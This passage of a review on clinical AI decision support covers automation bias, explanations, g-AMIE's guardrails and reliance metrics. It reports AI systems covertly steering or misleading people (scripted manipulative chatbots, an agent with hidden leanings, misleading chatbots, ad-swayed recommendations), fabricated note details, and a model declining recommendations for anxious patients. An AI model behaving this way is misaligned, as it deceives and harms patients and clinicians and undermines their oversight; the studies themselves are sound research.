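*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 lay people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel over another. Without a warning, people chose the promoted option 71.7% of the time. A warning they could dismiss with a click reduced this to 53.7%. When they had to type a reply to the warning before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the figure without a warning.

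With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the typed reply made the warning worse. But it doesn't support the common idea that making people write a reason makes them think. Participants could type anything to continue, much as clinicians can dismiss many drug alerts by typing "will monitor".

### Explanations and the cost of checking

When an AI system explains its advice, people often accept more of it, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations seemed an obvious remedy for over-reliance because a doctor who sees the system's reasons should be able to tell when they are bad. But people can be persuaded by a fluent argument without checking it, and *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model was. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: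 examples of similar cases, and displays of which features influenced the model.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the task.

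Suppose a doctor believes that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and would spend 40 minutes to avoid acting on a wrong one. If a check always finds the error, it is worth up to

0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes

of her time per case. Rereading the whole record takes ten minutes, so she accepts the recommendation unchecked. A two-page explanation that she can verify only by rereading the record changes nothing. A link to the two blood counts behind the recommendation lets her check it in 30 seconds, so she does. If the system improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the check is worth just 24 seconds to her, and even the link is too slow.

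This account fits the results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which lay participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one. But a proposed path or a corrected word is much easier to check than to find, which is rarely the case for a diagnosis.

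The most detailed test on doctors is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, to diagnose 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

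The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, counting only the top diagnosis on the ranked list. Each range covers cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Format | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
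| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists shown the reasoning agreed with about the same share of wrong diagnoses as those shown the short answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making right diagnoses more convincing. Radiologists also didn't appear to accept a diagnosis because they had checked the reasoning behind it. When the model reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, 94% of them agreed with it, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound.

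The model also got more cases right when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave short answers (75%). That difference of one case in 20 could account for up to 5 points of the 7-point lead over the short answer. The researchers checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the output was right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That second comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most.

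The result for the ranked list is the most surprising, because a list of possibilities seems to leave the most judgment to the physician. The researchers suggest that physicians see five named diagnoses, assume the list is complete, and stop looking for a sixth. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so they evidently did not notice the difference.

In another experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 and reported by Digital Health Insights, primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation or pictures of similar conditions. In some situations the explanations did more harm than good, and confident AI output easily swayed the lay participants. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) notes that explanations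 can also counter one bias while strengthening another.

### Displayed confidence and second opinions

If a doctor knew which recommendations were doubtful, she could focus on those. But displaying the model's confidence has done little so far. In the meal experiment, showing one group a line with the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis also list displaying uncertainty as having no effect, based on a single study. A percentage helps only if it is well calibrated and changes what the reader does.

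A more conspicuous display has worked with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six written cases. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of these. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

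If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. In Qazi's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points over six cases. The display may therefore have prevented roughly half of that loss, though the two trials used different models. The total score doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

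The light is a second opinion from other machines, and its value depends on whether their errors differ from the first model's. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 10 of every 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with about 9 of the first one's 10 errors and about 9 of its right answers. A doctor who looks closely at those 18 cases can catch nearly all of the first system's errors. If the systems share half of their errors and give the same wrong answers, the second will disagree with only 5 of the 10 errors, and the other 5 will get a green light. The researchers planted the errors in Qazi's trial, so there was no particular reason for other models to share them. A language model's own errors may be harder for similar models to catch.

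Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance, citing two studies. As in most of the research they review, the participants in those studies were probably not professionals judging cases in their own field.

### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also leave out the recommendation. For the man who vomited blood, it might show that his blood count has fallen since his last visit and that he takes a blood thinner, and let the doctor decide what to do. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* argues for building systems that support doctors' reasoning, for instance by pointing out evidence against a diagnosis they favor, instead of training models to imitate their decisions.

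Two experiments described earlier give this idea some support. Wrong advice about icing harmed pilots' performance more when it included a recommended action. Biased recommendations to call the police influenced clinicians, while biased flags for a risk of violence did not. The flags still conveyed the model's judgment, though, so an experiment that gave clinicians only the underlying evidence would be a better test.

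Leaving out the verdict also has a drawback. In the Everett trial, the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians with ordinary references. A hospital that hides the AI's diagnosis and shows only selected findings gives up part of that advantage unless the findings lead doctors to the same answer. The benefit of leaving out the verdict may also depend on the doctor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition gained more from explanations without recommendations than others did.

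This design is also harder to evaluate because there is no advice to accept or reject. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and reliance miss ways clinicians successfully use AI. A doctor who notices the blood thinner because the system displayed it, and then orders a test, has benefited without following any advice.

### When the gain is worth the loss

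Few of these experiments measured what happened to wrong advice and right advice separately.

| Measure | Participants | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first (*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*) | Physicians | Better at telling it from right advice | Gained more when it contradicted them |
| Answering first, waiting or asking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Lay people | Followed it less often | Probably lost some of the benefit |
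| Step-by-step reasoning in place of a short answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | Radiologists | No clear change | Agreed with it slightly more |
| Ranked list in place of a short answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | Radiologists | Agreed with it far more | Agreed with it slightly less |
| Traffic light and benchmark figure (Qazi and colleagues) | Physicians | Not separated | Not separated |

Answering first has the best support among professionals, although the Everett trial found no overall advantage for it.

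The value of a measure, like that of a professional's review, also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and, by the rough calculation above, lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right. Forcing therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the gain was tiny. If a system were wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The numbers for doctors are surely different, and a hospital might accept some loss of accuracy if the errors that forcing catches are the dangerous ones.

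It makes more sense to require effort from the doctor only where the advice is doubtful. If the system can identify a group of cases in which 40% of its recommendations are wrong, requiring that effort would raise accuracy in that group by about 4.6 points, and the doctor could handle the rest without delay. But she would then get no prompt to think when the system is confidently wrong.

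## Can a system do the preparatory work without settling the outcome?

A system can be limited to the work that comes before a decision, such as interviewing the patient and writing up the case. This is a more radical design than using the interface to change how a doctor weighs the system's advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It is called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, because it may not tell patients what they have or what to do about it. A physician decides that later.

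In *asynchronous oversight*, the physician reviews the case after the interview, whenever she has time. Live supervision takes more staff. At the telehealth company Alan, for example, a doctor has to rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

### How g-AMIE works

The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the patient's main complaint, medical history, drugs and family. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information gathered so far and uses this to choose the next question. It moves to the second phase when it has enough information for a preliminary list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

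In the second phase, the system asks questions that help distinguish the diagnoses on its list. If the man who vomited blood might have an ulcer or bleeding varices, it could ask about painkillers and alcohol. In the third phase, it gives him a summary to correct, invites questions, and tells him that a physician will receive the transcript.

He will probably ask whether it is serious. The interviewing model has instructions not to answer such questions, but Vedadi and colleagues consider instructions insufficient, since a model tuned to be helpful may still answer when a worried patient presses it. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individualized medical advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

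Another agent then writes a note in the standard medical format SOAP, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (what to do next). It writes the parts in that order, so the diagnosis builds on the summary. Finally, it drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

So g-AMIE does produce a verdict. The guardrail hides it from the patient, but the physician sees all of it in the "clinician cockpit," an editing screen that Google designed with ten physicians. The screen shows the transcript, the note and the drafted message. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sign off on the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. On Liu and Liu's autonomy gradient, this is human-confirmed execution.

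### The trial with simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individualized advice and write a note and a message. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview, and other physicians then rated everything.

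| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Drafted message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Physician's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in typed consultations or in holding back a diagnosis. Doctors learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take the history, so the rule was especially unnatural for them.

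Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text chat. The saving is approximate because the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer. Physicians said that reading and editing those notes took a lot of effort.

### What the physicians' edits added

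The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left them about as good in 43.

One reading is that g-AMIE's drafts needed little correction. The results for the other groups fit this. The leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 of g-AMIE's cases, 22 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 28 of the early-career doctors'. The physicians' edits improved 4, 10 and 12 cases respectively, so they helped more often in the groups with more wrong diagnoses. The comparison is rough, because an automated grader judged the accuracy of the diagnoses and physicians judged the effect of the edits.

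Some results also support the other reading, that review added little. The reviewing physicians accepted nearly all of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent physicians approved of only half of the reviewers' decisions in those cases. The usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately. With 4 improvements and 13 losses, the average improvement would have to matter more than three times as much as the average loss for review to help.

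Some of the 13 losses may reflect how the raters judged the notes. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and raters might mark down a diagnosis given without reasons. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual standards for medical notes don't work well for AI-written ones. Measuring diagnostic quality also leaves out other useful edits. The physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and often added tests or a more urgent level of care.

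The two readings are compatible, and neither shows that the physicians were in charge of the diagnosis, since a careful reviewer and a careless one will both sign a good draft. The trial would have been more informative if some physicians had received the same notes without the assessment and plan. Comparing their diagnoses with those of the other physicians would have shown how much g-AMIE's draft influenced the latter.

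### What counts as individualized advice

Vedadi and colleagues define *individualized medical advice* as a diagnosis based on a particular patient's symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to that patient's needs. The recommendation could be for a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. "Ulcers can bleed" is general information, whereas "you probably have a bleeding ulcer" is individualized advice.

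Many remarks are harder to classify. When a patient reported a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log of readings would be helpful. That sounds like a recommendation to this patient, but the rater did not count it as a definite violation. A nurse practitioner explained what a molar pregnancy is to a patient whose pathology report already gave that diagnosis. The explanation was general, but she also told the patient that someone should be monitoring her hormone levels. An early-career doctor committed a clear violation when he told a patient, before the supervising physician had agreed, that he would order blood work.

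While developing the guardrail, the researchers had three raters label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. The raters agreed on 80% of them, which leaves about 260 disputed turns, or between two and three per conversation. In the trial, a single rater checked each interview, so another rater might well have produced a figure other than 90.0%. Raters probably agree more easily on obvious violations, such as definite advice. The rater found definite advice in none of g-AMIE's interviews, 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 15% of those by early-career doctors.

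A strict definition can also be dangerous. If the man is still vomiting blood while he types, the system needs to tell him immediately to call an ambulance. That recommendation is tailored to him, and it can't wait for a physician to open the file. Any such system needs an exception for emergencies, but recognizing an emergency is a medical judgment about a particular patient.

### AMIE in a clinic

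*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses before the visit.

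A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing and was to stop it if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat was clearly distressing the patient, if AMIE's replies might cause clinical harm, or if the patient wanted to end it. The physician never had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. After each chat, the physician corrected any errors with the patient, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if patients had acted on AMIE's words alone.

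AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to the patients' records eight weeks later. However, the clinicians could read the list before seeing the patient, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses later counted as correct. Raters who did not know the source judged AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses to be of similar quality overall, and found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no control group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care or changed the clinicians' decisions.

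### Influence without a verdict

g-AMIE would still influence the physician if its note contained no diagnosis, because she would depend on the facts it had collected. In one trial case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could catch this by comparing the note with the transcript, but reading every transcript in full would take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

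The transcript also lacks answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. The case writers listed ten warning signs to ask about in each case, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A good doctor would not ask about every sign. But in the second phase, g-AMIE chooses its questions to distinguish the diagnoses already on its list. If a disease is missing from the list, the interview may produce little evidence for it, leaving the physician little reason to consider it.

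The order and choice of options matter too, as with the radiologists who saw ranked lists of diagnoses. *Accountability for large language models in health care* similarly argues that when patients consent to treatment, a model that arranges the information also determines what appears relevant.

The presence of a citation can affect whether doctors accept a model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. The answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways,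 such as plausibility, so the citation may not explain the whole gap.

A draft also sets a default, since disagreeing with g-AMIE's message takes more work than signing it. In interviews, some of the reviewing physicians wanted more flexible ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have decided differently with more options, so the 93.3% acceptance rate partly reflects the limited choices they had.

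The best evidence on how preparatory choices settle an outcome comes from data analysis. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in estimating cause and effect work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyze data on an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. The experts recommended either expanding or ending the program. Redacción Médica, a Spanish medical publication, appears to have covered this trial in *¿Cuánto te fías de tu Claude?* (2026), but the participants were not clinicians.

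Along the way, the participants made four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring a farm's productivity by its crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

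The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. On the influence measure from the start, this is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 out of a possible 1. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent leaned the other way than when it agreed with them.

A coin flip also determined whether the agent favored expanding or ending the program. This had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this result holds up, a person can resist a system's view of the final question and still reach the conclusion that its preparatory work led to.

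When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A German trainee doctor in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainee may be right, but the analysts' accounts suggest that people are poor judges of whether they have been persuaded.

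Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The agent also helped. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But if one model has the same leanings everywhere, thousands of analysts may make the same debatable choice and mistake this for independent agreement. The researchers suggest that the agent give the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first.

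Doctors may be just as easy to steer. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 225 physicians they studied made at least one harmful decision when a chatbot was secretly instructed to mislead them, and hardly any suspected it.

Such a slant can arise without anyone intending it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test in which 12 models recommended drugs for 33 written cases. When a clearly labeled advertisement preceded the case, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) adds that the shift was between acceptable drugs, so a doctor checking for errors would have found none, and that only about 30% of the answers mentioned the advertisement. The effect exceeded 20 percentage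 points for the Gemini models and was not clear for the most advanced Claude models tested, from February 2026. Its effect on what doctors prescribe is unknown. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found evidence outside medicine that AI systems favor their own provider's products, but neither of the two relevant studies in consumer health showed systematic commercial steering.

### Ways of enforcing the limit

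A developer who wants a system to prepare a decision without making it can enforce that limit in several ways. The table shows how each would apply if the man asked whether he could stay at home.

| Method | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt tells the model to leave the answer to the physician | The model gives in to a worried patient |
| Training | The model has learned to decline such questions | It declines or answers depending on the wording |
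| Separate checker | A second agent finds the advice and removes it | It doesn't recognize the advice |
| Withheld permission | The software sends no diagnosis or order until the physician approves it | The physician approves without checking |

Instructions are easy to write and change, and in the trial g-AMIE followed its instructions even when a patient asked directly about cancer. But the same instruction may have different effects in different models. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models the same clinical cases with incomplete evidence and let each decide, ask for more information or defer. Depending on the pair compared, two models chose different first actions in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. A hospital that switches models may therefore change which decisions the system leaves to clinicians, even if the prompt stays the same.

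Training could make a model harder to talk out of the limit, but a general tendency toward caution is not enough. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* presented 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms to three models. Claude always committed to a recommendation when the prompt described the patient in the third person, but declined to commit in 13 cases when the same patients spoke for themselves and sounded anxious. A hospital can't rely on a limit that depends on how the patient sounds, even though withholding an answer from an anxious patient may be sensible.

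A separate checker has a simpler job than the interviewer, because it only has to judge one reply and doesn't have to keep a patient happy. Small failure rates still add up over a conversation. Suppose an interviewing model puts advice in 10% of its replies and the checker catches 90% of it. Then 1% of replies contain advice that gets through, and in a conversation with 13 replies the chance of at least one such reply is

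1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

if the failures are independent. The checker also can't be better than its definition of advice. In g-AMIE, the interviewer and the checker run on the same underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may misjudge the same remarks.

Withholding permission for an action prevents an AI system from taking it, regardless of the model's judgment. The telehealth company K Health uses a chatbot to interview patients and suggest treatments, but a physician must explicitly approve every prescription, so even a persuasive patient can't get one from the chatbot alone. This method suits prescriptions, orders and finished messages, which software can hold back. It works less well for live conversation, where the chatbot's replies can include both advice and harmless questions. Holding back only the advice requires a checker, while having a person approve every reply requires that person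 to be present during the interview.

None of these methods limits how much the system's draft influences the physician who reviews it. To do that, a hospital has to withhold information from her as well, at least for a time. The clinic study withheld AMIE's treatment plans from both patients and their clinicians, so the plans could not affect anyone's care. g-AMIE could show the physician the transcript and the first half of the note, and reveal its diagnosis and plan only after she has entered her own. She would lose some of the 40% time saving, and the facts she sees would still depend on which questions g-AMIE asked.

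## How can anyone tell who is really deciding?

An acceptance rate, such as the 93.3% for g-AMIE's messages, doesn't distinguish doctors who checked the advice and agreed with it from doctors who accepted it without checking. Researchers can most easily tell the two apart before a hospital starts using a system, when they can choose cases with known answers and ask doctors for a judgment before showing them the advice.

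### Tests with known answers

Such a test records the doctor's first judgment, the system's advice and the doctor's final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of grading them in 22 studies. Researchers in ten studies took the traditional view, ignoring the first judgment and checking only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten studies used the appropriateness view, counting only cases where either the person or the system was right at the start, but not both. The other two used the dominance view, labelling all eight combinations and classifying them as beneficial or detrimental depending on the final decision.

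Suppose two teams of doctors judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same system. Before the doctors in either team see the system's advice, they and the system are both right in 730 cases, only the system is right in 120, only the doctors are right in 70, and both are wrong in 80. Alone, the doctors would be right 80% of the time and the system 85%. Both teams keep their answer whenever the advice matches it, so they differ only in how they handle the 190 disagreements.

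| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 30 | 70 |
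| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 90 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 30 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 730 | 730 |

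Some of these labels are confusing. In the dominance view, a doctor who drops a wrong answer for right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most writers use "over-reliance" only for following wrong advice. The 80 cases in the top row count as over-reliance in the traditional view, even though the doctors would have made the same mistakes without the system.

Researchers summarize such results in a few rates. The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) limits its measures of appropriate reliance to these disagreements, because a person who agreed from the start gives no clear sign of relying on the system. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) also take into account who was right. *How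 Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 930/1,000 = 93% | 930/1,000 = 93% |
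| Switch rate | 120/190 = 63% | 120/190 = 63% |
| RAIR | 90/120 = 75% | 50/120 = 42% |
| RSR | 40/70 = 57% | 0/70 = 0% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 78% |

The teams agree with the system equally often and change their minds equally often. Yet Team A does better than either the doctors or the system alone, while Team B does worse than its doctors would have done without the system. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the appropriateness view counts reliance as appropriate only when the pair achieves complementary performance, meaning that it outperforms both the person and the AI alone, as Team A narrowly does.

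RAIR and RSR are informative only as a pair. A doctor who always takes the advice scores 100% and 0%, and one who never takes it scores 0% and 100%, but neither is telling good advice from bad. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the AI is right × RAIR) − (share where only the person is right × (1 − RSR))

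This is a gain of 6 percentage points for Team A (0.12 × 0.75 − 0.07 × 0.43) and a loss of 2 percentage points for Team B (0.12 × 0.42 − 0.07 × 1).

For numerical judgments such as a dose, the weight of advice measures how far the person moves toward the system's estimate, but not whether the move was wise. If a doctor first chooses 20 milligrams, the system suggests 40 and the right dose is 22, a weight of 0.5 means she settles on 30, which is much further from the right dose than her first choice.

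Even the term "over-reliance" can refer to different measures. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 30/190, or 16%, for Team A. In the traditional view, over-reliance means following wrong advice, which Team A did in 110 of the 150 cases where the system was wrong, or 73%. A hospital given a vendor's over-reliance figure should therefore find out what it is a percentage of.

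A combined score can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations did not measurably improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. The explanations may just have made people slightly more willing to follow advice, which raises the combined score if most of the advice is right.

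Professionals may also fail to distinguish fair advice from unfair advice. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, which used two AI systems, only one of them designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

These tests need many cases because few of them count toward RSR. In the invented example, only 70 of the 1,000 cases do, so the 95% margin of error for RSR is about 12 points either way. At that rate, a test with 40 cases would include about three that count. Researchers can raise that number by adding more wrong advice, but too much of it may make doctors unusually suspicious.

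Asking doctors for a first judgment, as 20 of the 22 studies did, may make them more careful than they would be at work. People also change some answers simply because they look twice, so a good test includes a group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any advice.

### What an override log leaves out

Once a system is in use, the hospital usually knows what the system advised and what the doctor did, but not what the doctor would have done alone or, in many cases, which of the two was right. The hospital's log would show the same 7% override rate for both teams.

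EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The recommendations may have been good, or the officers may not have checked them. Staff may also not feel free to disagree. When Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

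A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes a British respiratory unit that used a score based on patients' vital signs. Staff did not escalate care as a direct result of 93.5% of the scores of 5 or more. Alert fatigue could explain this, but staff also seem to have used their own judgment. About 15% of the patients whose care they escalated had scored below 5, and they were especially likely to act when a patient needed more oxygen. Escalated patients were also more likely to die than others with the same average score, which suggests that staff recognized some danger that the average didn't reflect. This doesn't show that they were right not to escalate care after the other high scores.

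An average override rate can also hide one-sided checking. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. A doctor might similarly think hard about every recommended admission but approve every recommended discharge. The hospital should therefore report override rates separately for each kind of recommendation.

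Many organizations can't even count overrides reliably. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that this requires linking a person's action to the system's earlier output, and that production systems often don't record the link. A useful log would contain the advice, the model version, when the doctor saw the advice, which records she opened, what she decided, and any later change. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* also tells organizations to analyze how often and why reviewers accept or reject the output.

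### Recording a first judgment

The most direct way to fill the gap is to take a random sample of cases and ask doctors for their own decision before showing them the advice. EDPS suggests this as a way to detect automation bias in tasks that aren't urgent, and notes that some radiology workflows already encourage clinicians to judge first. The hospital can then calculate the switch rate immediately, and RAIR and RSR once it knows the right answers.

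Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice takes little extra time if the added minute per case in the Everett trial is typical. The main ethical concern is delay, so the hospital should leave out emergencies. The results may also be misleading, because a doctor who has to commit herself may think harder than usual, or may enter a careless first answer because she knows advice is coming. Comparing override rates helps to reveal this. If doctors override 12% of the advice when they answer first and 7% otherwise, the sample doesn't represent their ordinary work.

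### Withholding advice at random

A hospital can instead let the system produce advice for every patient but hide it for a random few. The doctors' decisions about those patients show how often they would have agreed anyway. The net influence of the advice is then

share of disagreements removed = 1 − (override rate when shown / disagreement rate when hidden)

For both invented teams, this is 1 − 7/19, or 63%. The formula assumes that seeing the advice rarely makes a doctor decide against it.

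In the Dane County trial, the judge agreed with the pretrial score's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it. Showing it to the judge cut the disagreement rate only from 30.1% to 24.5%, a reduction of about 19%. Dyevre cites a finding that judges who saw a pretrial score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but that rate alone doesn't show that the score strongly influenced them.

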